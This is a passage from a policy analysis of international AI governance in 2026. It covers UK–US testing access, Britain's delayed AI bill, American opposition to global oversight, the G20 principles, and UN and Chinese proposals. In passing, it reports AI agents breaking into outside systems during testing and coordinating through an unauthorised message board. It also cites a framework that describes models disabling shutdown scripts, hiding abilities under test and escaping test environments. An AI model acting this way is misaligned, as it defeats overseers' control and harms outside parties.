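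The information channel could carry the sensitive test results that the Paris Call's public repository leaves out, but it is open to only five countries. The British government has moved to set a similar limit in its cyber security bill, restricting international information sharing to the Five Eyes, the European Economic Area and Switzerland, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Such limits are normal for secrets, but they exclude Japan, which has its own testing institute, and India and Brazil, which Burnham mentioned as countries that Britain could bring together.

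The Canadian agreement also shows that two governments can have a testing partnership without having the same policy. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had signed the Finnish-led call three weeks before the renewal, but Burnham had not.

The arrangement with the United States matters more because most of the models come from there. In April 2024 the two governments signed a memorandum under which their institutes would share methods, exchange staff and run joint tests. Late that year the institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before release. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a mission closer to industry's interests. In September 2025 the two countries signed a broader technology agreement, also non-binding, in which they promised more joint work on measurement and staff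 exchanges between the institutes.

### Seventeen days without new models

This relationship faltered in September 2026. On the 24th, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the request, which came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies", as Stan reported, and explained that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

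The concern was reasonable, because if a new model can find unknown weaknesses in software, a government will want to repair its own computers before more people, even those it trusts, have access to the model. But the institute's work depends on seeing models early, and the companies put their own government's request first. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, and said it was working with the American government to widen access quickly. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

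The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, when the Telegraph reported the change. Reuters, in a report carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), interpreted the change as a softening of the American stance on international safety work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Anthropic had been holding back before the first report, so the real interruption was probably longer.

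Defenders of the British approach can say that the alliance worked, since Britain got its access back within weeks and without a public quarrel. The White House did not explain the reversal, so it is unknown whether it valued the institute's findings, gave way to British diplomacy or had finished its own tests. Britain could not have forced the reversal and can't stop its access from being cut off again.

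Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access to models. They suggest that it help British firms that test and certify AI, set the requirements for firms that check AI used in critical infrastructure, and research verification. All of this would be useful even if companies refused to show the institute their next models. The two also warn against spreading a small technical staff over too many jobs. An institute that saw frontier models only after release would have less to offer other governments, which can already buy access to those models.

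### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Once in office, the government agreed with the Commons science committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" publish proposals for consultation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, meaning an Act of Parliament would define its role.

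Such an Act would make it harder for a later government to close the institute, but would not necessarily let the institute demand access to a model. Its stated purpose was to strengthen the institute's *voluntary* work with developers. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. A leading research group favours a dedicated regulator with the power to compel access to models and set conditions for their release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group*. Keeping the regulator separate from the institute might protect some of the frankness between scientists and companies, but the regulator would need its own experts or a right to borrow the institute's.

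Ministers were drafting a frontier AI bill when the Tony Blair Institute wrote *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, but they have not introduced it. In May 2026 Narayan gave the Commons a different plan, which Westminster Brief reproduced. The government would build up the AI Security Institute, develop a private industry that checks AI, and ensure "robust regulation at the point of use", meaning that the medical regulator would deal with AI in hospitals and the financial regulator with AI in banks.

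Regulation at the point of use works best when harm occurs where the product is used. In the July incidents, companies' own agents broke into outside systems during testing, before there was any customer for a British regulator to supervise. The Commons business committee therefore lists weak controls on training and internal use as one of ten gaps in British policy.

By the autumn the government seemed unsure how far to regulate AI. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described ministers as struggling to agree on how strict the rules should be and which risks they should address. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

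*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a 19 October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. If a power company relies on an AI model, for example, the government could treat the model's developer as a critical supplier and bring it under the bill. Smith objected that ministers had added such a broad power at the last main stage for amendments, when Parliament had little time to examine it.

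The clause may prove narrower in practice. The government still has to consult industry and write secondary legislation before companies know what it requires. The clause is meant to protect essential services from cyber risks, so it would be a poor basis for acting against a model that helps someone make a pathogen. Even so, the government was seeking a legal power over foreign developers while telling Parliament that a dedicated AI law could wait.

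### Agreement first or law first

On 30 November Burnham said common international principles should come before a British AI bill. He accepted that the cyber bill does not cover all the problems AI raises. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government had set no timetable for an AI bill.

There is a serious argument for waiting to legislate. Even the MPs who want a law concede that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. The government can fine a company's local office or stop the company from selling in Britain, but a company that finds British rules too burdensome can release its models elsewhere first. Companies would also find it cheaper to follow one set of rules than to meet a separate British test, and rules that Britain wrote alone might have to change once the G20 agreed on something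 else.

Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. She attributes the delays to regulation. But Britain had no frontier AI law, so companies must have had other reasons, perhaps including data protection rules or the cost of launching in a smaller market. The four-point gap between Britain and the EU might be a better estimate of the effect of a dedicated law, if AI rules explain the gap at all. How serious that effect is depends on which models were late and by how long. A few weeks' delay to a video generator matters less than the same delay to a model that British security teams need to find vulnerabilities.

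Members of both houses of Parliament are now calling for legislation. Seven of the eleven members of the Commons business committee, including Byrne, belong to the governing party. After hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees in October, Byrne said in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that companies could not have the "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control". In its November report the committee called for powers to obtain models and halt their release, mandatory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that members of the House of Lords had asked in September for an emergency power to shut down dangerous systems.

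Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a law for largely different reasons. Its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused", with no single body to coordinate it, and thought developers were too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The government replied on 20 November and emphasised the role of existing regulators. A bill could address either these harms or the dangers of frontier models in training without addressing the other.

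The case for acting now also doesn't depend on Britain's ability to control American companies. A British law requiring access to models would probably not have settled September's dispute, because OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced a demand from London and a contrary request from Washington. They could have complied with both by launching later in Britain. But Britain doesn't need Washington's permission to protect whistleblowers, provide for compensation for British victims or require companies to report incidents that affect Britain, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A law could cover these measures first and leave common technical tests to the international talks.

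Waiting for the G20 summit would also delay new legal duties for companies. G20 leaders are due to meet in Britain in November 2027, and whatever they agree will probably not be legally binding. If ministers started to consult on a bill only after that, the duties would be unlikely to take effect before 2029. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that AI might develop too quickly for governments to wait for the summit before putting safeguards in place, and that some people in AI companies had told him that "intervention is needed".

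## The American case for national rules and competition

Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a single set of global principles for AI. The United States used its turn as chair in 2026 to win support for letting each country write its own rules instead. American officials argue that safety depends mainly on which countries build the best systems, and that elected governments can control those systems better than an international body could.

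### Leadership as a safety policy

Vice President Vance set out the American position in Paris in February 2025, telling delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that America wanted to be other countries' partner of choice. He also warned them that cheap technology from an authoritarian state could let that state into their information systems. Vance sought to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", as Kratsios put it in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

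Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* summarises his explanation of the strategy, which uses the example of 5G mobile networks. Much of the world adopted equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei, and when security concerns arose, many countries found it too cumbersome to replace. A health ministry that builds its records system around a Chinese model could find it just as hard to replace, and a later safety agreement wouldn't change who supplied its updates.

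According to GovCIO Media's *White House Science Chief*, Kratsios argued that the world would have a common language for regulating AI if it bought American chips, cloud services, models and applications. On this view, exports can achieve some of what other governments expect from treaties.

The White House made this official policy in the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. The plan aims to keep America's lead and make the country the "global partner of choice", according to Kratsios's *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025). These aims can conflict. Nextgov/FCW's *White House tech director breaks down plan to balance AI national security* (2025) reported that Kratsios wanted export controls on the "highest end of semiconductors" but wide use of American technology otherwise. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to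 approved customers in China. Such sales may keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but they also help those developers train better models.

### The case against global bodies

The Action Plan accuses several international bodies, including the UN, the OECD and the G20, of promoting burdensome rules or vague codes of conduct. It also complains that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. This second complaint has some basis, since the *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing facial recognition standards at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency whose standards many developing countries adopt. But a government that stays away from such bodies leaves more of the drafting to its rivals, and the plan itself tells American officials to use their position in them to counter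 authoritarian influence.

Global bodies are also slow. China or Russia can veto a Security Council resolution, whereas the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June without waiting for anyone. A national government can also correct a mistake that quickly if it wants to.

The democratic argument is that citizens can vote out a government that regulates AI badly, but not an international agency. Countries may also reasonably differ on how much risk to accept in return for, say, faster medical research. Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that America rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he said much the same in New Delhi five months later, and added that AI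 could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control".

He returned to the Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he said worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create new global structures. He offered allies a share in the benefits instead. The Center on International Cooperation also quotes him warning that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

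Trump had been blunter the day before, when he told the General Assembly that international oversight was a "globalist scheme", according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). The article also reports that he had earlier dismissed the existential threat from AI as a "hoax". Kratsios's argument doesn't depend on the threat being a hoax, because someone can believe that people might lose control of AI and still doubt that the UN could prevent it.

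The administration is open to some international checks. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that America would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The Action Plan calls for research on how to interpret and control AI systems, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. American officials seem willing to cooperate on specific dangers as long as no standing body gains authority over American companies.

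### What Chapel Hill commits countries to

G20 innovation ministers met at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. They agreed on a statement that calls on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, while allowing them to take part in international discussions. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, stressed that all 20 members had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The United States can now cite that commitment in response to any member that proposes a global regulator.

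Ministers set out the policy in more detail in the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). Under the principles, governments should rely on existing regulators in each sector where they can, and write new rules only for problems that existing law can't adequately address. When considering a rule, they should also weigh what would be lost by adopting a technology late or not at all.

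The wording is weak, however. Ministers "aim to" follow the principles and "seek to" remove trade barriers. They use the firmer "will" mostly for promises to bring AI into public services and train workers. Neither text sets a deadline or a penalty, and neither mentions frontier models, weapons or loss of control.

Britain therefore took on no legal duty, and its plan to regulate AI at the point of use already fits the principles. A frontier AI bill would also fit them, because existing regulators don't supervise models during training. The sovereignty sentence is harder to reconcile with Burnham's hope of common global standards, but he can answer that a sovereign country may choose to adopt the same standard as its neighbours. The statement also encourages members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is much of the AI Security Institute's work.

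China also gave up little. It already has its own rules on algorithms, training data and the labelling of AI-generated content, according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026), and the statement leaves them in place. Ministers did agree to look at "unnecessary" trade barriers, including forced technology transfer, which American officials have long blamed on China. But Beijing can deny that it forces anyone, or call its rules necessary. China only partly accepted a separate text from G20 finance ministers because of passages on trade imbalances and debt, according to MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026). Its willingness to refuse that language suggests that it saw little to object to in the innovation statement. At the same meeting, its vice-minister was still arguing for the UN as the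 main channel for AI standards.

### A testing body with a trade mission

The US government's AI testing body opened under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

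CAISI still tests models, especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, under voluntary agreements with developers. But Lutnick also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to work for American dominance of international AI standards. Its partners in the evaluation network are therefore dealing with a testing body that also advocates for American industry.

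Objecting to foreign rules on American models is hard to reconcile with the principle that elected governments should set their own rules, since that principle also lets European governments set strict rules for American models sold in Europe. The administration can reply that Europe has a right to regulate and America has a right to object. That is fair, but it defends American companies' access to foreign markets more than it defends national rule-making.

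CAISI also tests foreign models. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average twelve times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. A government choosing a model would want to know this, but it would also want a tester with no stake in American exports to repeat the result.

It's unclear how much CAISI can now offer its partners. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of its parent agency took over temporarily, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). By November CAISI still had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Closer ties to the White House might give the testers more influence over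 decisions about new models. But they also make it harder for other governments to treat CAISI's findings as independent, and those governments can't check unpublished findings.

Some Republicans want to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding. In June a House committee advanced a bill from one of them, Jay Obernolte, that would do both, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

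### The dispute inside America

In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly and to open their labs fully to independent evaluators. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that many of the models run on, called the fears overblown, according to Roytburg.

Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that their companies had sometimes delayed releases for safety reasons, but that voluntary restraint was not enough, as Swartz reported in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards* (2026). Altman used the democratic argument to support cooperation. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions, and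 that accountable governments would need to cooperate internationally.

In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their offices, and the government could block a dangerous training run. Amodei opposes a general pause but would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait would give testers time to look for hidden flaws, which could affect the next model because AI systems already do part of the research on their successors.

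David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors, a danger Vance had also raised in Paris. If complying with a new law cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% for one that earns $500 million. Legislators could reduce the problem by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier. Amodei's waiting period would apply first to the companies with the strongest models, including his own, so it is harder to explain as an attempt to protect them.

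Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand of developers:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
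- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways they didn't intend. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

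None of the three bills was law by 4 December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. All three would leave decisions with an American regulator, so a member of Congress who shares Kratsios's objection to global governance could still vote for them.

The administration says it prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, but it still intervenes in their business. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the government stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model. Roytburg reported that Trump has claimed "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Officials can use such powers faster than Congress can pass a law, but neither the companies nor foreign governments can predict when officials will use them, because there is no published standard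 for when a model is too dangerous.

There are signs that the White House is becoming more willing to cooperate on particular problems, though it still objects to global oversight. On 29 September it announced an executive order on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and an accord with industry, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). It let the British institute resume testing new American models in October, sent its Treasury secretary to Macron's meeting in November, and has reached a narrow deal with China on AI incidents. But it refused to sign the Paris Call, and Sacks attacked Amodei's plan after that.

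### Whether competition raises the risk

Competition may make AI more dangerous. A developer that fears coming second has a reason to shorten its tests, and a government with the same fear has a reason to let it. The September appeal is some evidence of this pressure, because the companies' leaders would have less need to ask their rivals to join them if they could slow down alone without losing ground. The July incidents are also a problem for the administration's case, because both companies involved were American, and leadership by a democracy didn't prevent those failures.

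The administration replies that if America slows down, China will catch up, and the world will then depend on systems from a less trustworthy government. Delangue's account of the July attack supports part of this argument, because it shows that safeguards that hinder defenders can push them towards a rival's products. According to Reuters, he told the Security Council that Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

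Competition can also reward safety when an unsafe model would harm its buyer. The Chapel Hill statement predicts that consumers will choose the best models in a free market, and a company will probably drop a model that leaks its customers' data. But buyers have much less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, such as Hugging Face, which wasn't attacked through a product it had bought. The market will therefore tend to provide too few of these safeguards.

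America's lead may also be too short to allow long delays. The AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months between closed and open-weight models on cyber tasks. If America's lead is the same length, and Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next American model by the full wait, the delay would use up about 30% to 75% of that lead. This could happen again with each much stronger model. The actual loss would probably be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

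The reply is therefore strongest against long delays that only American companies observe, and weaker against a duty to report incidents, which need not delay a release. It also doesn't justify every pressure that American companies put on each other. If OpenAI cuts a week of testing to release a model before Anthropic does, it adds only a week to America's lead over China and gives Anthropic a reason to cut a week too.

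## The case for working through the United Nations

The American position leaves each government free to regulate AI as it likes, but most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate. Their citizens use models from a few foreign firms, which decide how thoroughly to test a model and when to withdraw it. Kenyans can't vote out an American government that handles AI badly, so the accountability to voters that American officials stress doesn't extend to them. Supporters of the United Nations conclude that only a forum open to every country can make legitimate rules for a technology that will affect them all.

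António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Geneva in July 2026 that most nations "have had no say in decisions that will shape their futures" (UN, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Xinhua reported that Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council in September that the concentration of power was a major threat from AI, alongside catastrophic misuse and loss of control.

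A practical argument for working through the United Nations is that an agreement among rich countries leaves gaps if a dangerous model can do harm from any country where someone runs it. Guterres warned in February that regions with incompatible standards would face higher costs and weaker safety, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026).

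The UN represents governments, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and many member governments don't hold free elections. A majority of UN votes may therefore not represent most people. But the UN still includes the governments of far more people than the G7, whose members have about a tenth of the world's population.

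### What its supporters want

Guterres wants a global framework with minimum requirements for frontier models and independent oversight that covers the companies that develop them. China also wants a global framework, but gives more weight to national sovereignty and to every country's right to obtain the technology. Many developing countries mainly want a vote and the means to build, test and use AI themselves.

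They made that last claim at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, which ended on 23 November 2026. The participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models, to give each country a basic level of computing power. They also asked for stronger institutions to deal with AI risks in poorer countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

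Requests like these matter for safety, even if they can sound like development aid, because testing depends on the same resources. A health ministry that wants to know whether a foreign model gives safe advice on doses in Swahili needs computing power, local data and trained staff. It can't rely on a test that a British institute runs in English. But a government could use the same chips to process taxes faster and never test a model, so donors who care about safety would also have to pay for testers.

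These supporters can easily agree on a statement about fair access, but agreeing on oversight is harder. On 24 November Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that states should not use a technological advantage to interfere in others' internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). A government that holds this view could treat a foreign inspector in one of its laboratories as interference.

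### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies, one to assess the evidence on AI and one where governments can discuss it. Both deal only with civilian uses.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. Candidates applied through an open call, Guterres proposed a list of 40, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. They come from governments, companies, universities and civil society, and serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity, which is meant to keep their employers from influencing the work. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa are the co-chairs.

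The Panel must publish a report every year but doesn't tell governments which rules to adopt. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the members' terms began. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on children, and warns that safeguards cannot keep up with what the models can do. Bengio said at the release that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm (UN, 2026). The report also found that AI's benefits will not be shared fairly unless governments invest in infrastructure and skills (Media Rights Agenda, *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment*).

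The Panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. An annual report is slow for this subject, so the Panel also writes shorter briefs. According to the Center on International Cooperation, by the time the General Assembly opened in September the Panel had published a brief on the July attack on Hugging Face, which described how OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, so governments now receive two overlapping assessments. The Panel has the advantage that the General Assembly chose its members, so developing countries can less easily dismiss its findings as the view of a rich country.

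The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Two UN agencies, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, coordinate its secretariat. The Panel presented its findings there, and governments and others discussed them. The Dialogue cannot make binding decisions. The two leading AI powers used it to set out opposing views. The United States argued that heavy regulation would hold back breakthroughs, while China presented its cheap open models as a way to reduce inequality, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

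The most specific proposals at the opening came from Guterres himself. He asked companies to sign a child safety pledge with three rules:

- No company should release a system that children can reach until it has tested the system for their safety, under independent oversight.
- Companies must stop their models from producing sexual images of children, and must detect, report and remove such images.
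- A system must stop and connect a child in distress to a human who can help.

An outsider could check whether a company had kept these promises, which isn't true of much of the Paris Call. But the pledge is voluntary, and Guterres didn't have to negotiate its wording with 193 governments.

He also reported that more than 20 states had nominated centres for a network that will share training and knowledge, and he promised to send the Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund for AI. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars the year before, and he called public money for developing countries "a rounding error" by comparison. The fund will need donors, and the Assembly cannot make the United States or China contribute.

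### A framework within a year

At the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible, independent oversight. He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses so others could learn from them. The next day he told the Security Council that AI companies should answer for their products as the makers of aircraft and medicines do, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

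The deadline falls in November 2027, the month of the G20 summit in Britain. Before then the Dialogue will meet in New York and the Panel should publish its first full report, so governments would have a place to talk and evidence to use. But Guterres can't start negotiations unless member states agree to hold them, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

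A "framework" for frontier AI by November 2027 is plausible if it means a non-binding text, but not if it means a working system of independent oversight. In 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text on digital cooperation, less than six months after its first draft. A treaty could take much longer. States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, and in 2023 Guterres asked them to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. In November 2026 he was still urging them to open negotiations.

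### China's proposals abroad

China has put forward more detailed plans for a UN-centred system than any other large power. Its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) has thirteen points, most of them about development, including data centres, shared data, open-source software and the use of AI in industry. It calls the UN the "main channel" and supports both the Panel and the Dialogue.

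The plan's point on safety proposes to sort AI systems by risk, build a system for testing them, share information about threats and make AI services traceable. Elsewhere, the plan suggests "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", so that one country could rely on another's tests. This would go further than the Paris Call. However, the plan sets no limit on what a model may do and does not specify who would check China's own developers.

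Fu defended the same approach at the Security Council's 23 September meeting on frontier AI. According to Xinhua, he said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people, and that each state should be free to choose its AI products. He criticised exclusive "small circles" that force countries to take sides, warning that they would split technical standards and make systems incompatible. He also asked for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation on AI risks, and a greater say for developing countries.

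Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and eight more joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Russia and South Africa, but not India or any G7 country. A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out.

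WAICO's priorities are training, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN, none of which requires it to test a frontier model. Veronika Blablová, one of the researchers in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), thinks WAICO so far mostly gathers projects China was already running with individual countries.

It is odd that China calls the UN the main channel but founded WAICO, a separate organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. China says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter and will help carry out UN agreements. Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of China's earlier initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His approval gives WAICO some standing, but the General Assembly has no control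 over it.

### China's rules at home

On 14 September 2026 China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee, TC260, wrote under the guidance of the internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) openly discusses loss of control, describing models that disabled shutdown scripts to keep working, hid their abilities when they recognised a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems. It also warns that AI may speed up its own improvement beyond what people can foresee or control, and calls for research into common rules on catastrophic risks.

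Western safety researchers could have written much of that list. Other parts reflect the Chinese government's interests. The framework treats the output of illegal information as a danger, and in China that includes some political speech. It lists other countries' export controls as a risk to the supply chain. Its "first" task is to promote AI innovation, an aim that an American official could share.

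The framework isn't mandatory, but regulators may use it as a benchmark, law professor Wen Yuheng said in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). China's revised Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but created no new legal requirements for it, and new guidelines on AI emergencies barely touched on frontier risks, according to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The think tank also found that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

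Both issues predate the July incidents and the new framework, so official concern may have grown since. Britain, like China, is calling for common rules before it has binding rules of its own on frontier risks.

The contrast is sharper on openness. China tells other governments that they should be free to choose their AI, but it doesn't give its own users similar freedom. Its censorship system, the Great Firewall, blocks much foreign online content.

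Open access also conflicts with safety, and TC260's framework acknowledges that open models are harder to protect and repair. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into breaking their rules than comparable Western ones. But a developing country may reasonably accept that risk. Models that run on a country's own computers, and that no foreign government can switch off, looked more attractive after the American cutoff in June.

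### Whether 193 states can agree on anything precise

Critics of the UN expect that a text acceptable to nearly every government will have little substance. Countries that want to limit frontier models would have to reach agreement with countries that want more access to them and with an American government that rejects global governance altogether. Even the much smaller G20 agreed only on the loosely worded Carolina Principles.

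The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, however. It appointed the Panel even though the United States voted no, and it could adopt a detailed framework the same way. But its resolutions on such matters don't bind states, and most of the leading developers are based in the United States. A vote can therefore produce a stronger text than consensus would, but lose the support of the government with the most power to apply it.

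Weak agreements can lead to strong ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to little more than research and cooperation on the ozone layer, but two years later the Montreal Protocol set binding limits on the chemicals that damage it. The convention gave governments a forum and a shared body of evidence, much as the Panel and the Dialogue might. Ozone was an easier problem, though, because only a few chemicals were involved and manufacturers were developing substitutes, while an AI company has no substitute that would let it give up its most capable model without losing business.

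The UN could also leave the most technical work to others. A common definition of an AI incident, which Bengio requested in September, would help every country and require little from most of them. Smaller groups could agree on tests and bring the results to the UN. The Center on International Cooperation sees the UN's universal processes as a place where such efforts "might eventually meet". Creating a body with real powers over frontier AI, as some have proposed, would require much more.

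### Whose interests China's plans serve

Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, argues that China uses the UN to spread a view of technology in which the state controls information and individual rights come second. Its training programmes and exports support this effort by making other countries more dependent on Chinese systems. According to DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026), a government that adopts one layer of Chinese technology has a reason to buy the next from China too, because the parts fit together.

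Kratsios recommends nearly the same strategy for American technology, and Basu acknowledges that the United States shaped the rules of the internet to suit its own values and companies. A government that wants influence may also care about safety. MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, collects Chinese warnings about catastrophic risk in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It quotes Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who told the Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

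China gives up little by issuing warnings, so each proposal is better judged by what China would have to give up under it. Open models and training courses win it customers and goodwill, and a stronger General Assembly would give more weight to countries it has courted for years. China would have to give something up to let foreign experts test an unreleased Chinese model, or to promptly report a failure in a Chinese laboratory. The Action Plan supports testing and information sharing in general, but it doesn't offer either of these.

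Developing countries have so far taken help from China without giving up their other partners. Basu wrote in May that they had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing, but dozens joined WAICO within a few months. One of them, Kenya, is also a founding member of the evaluation network, alongside the United States and Britain. A country with two suppliers can ask each for better terms, including a chance to test the models before buying them.

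## The European case for binding law first

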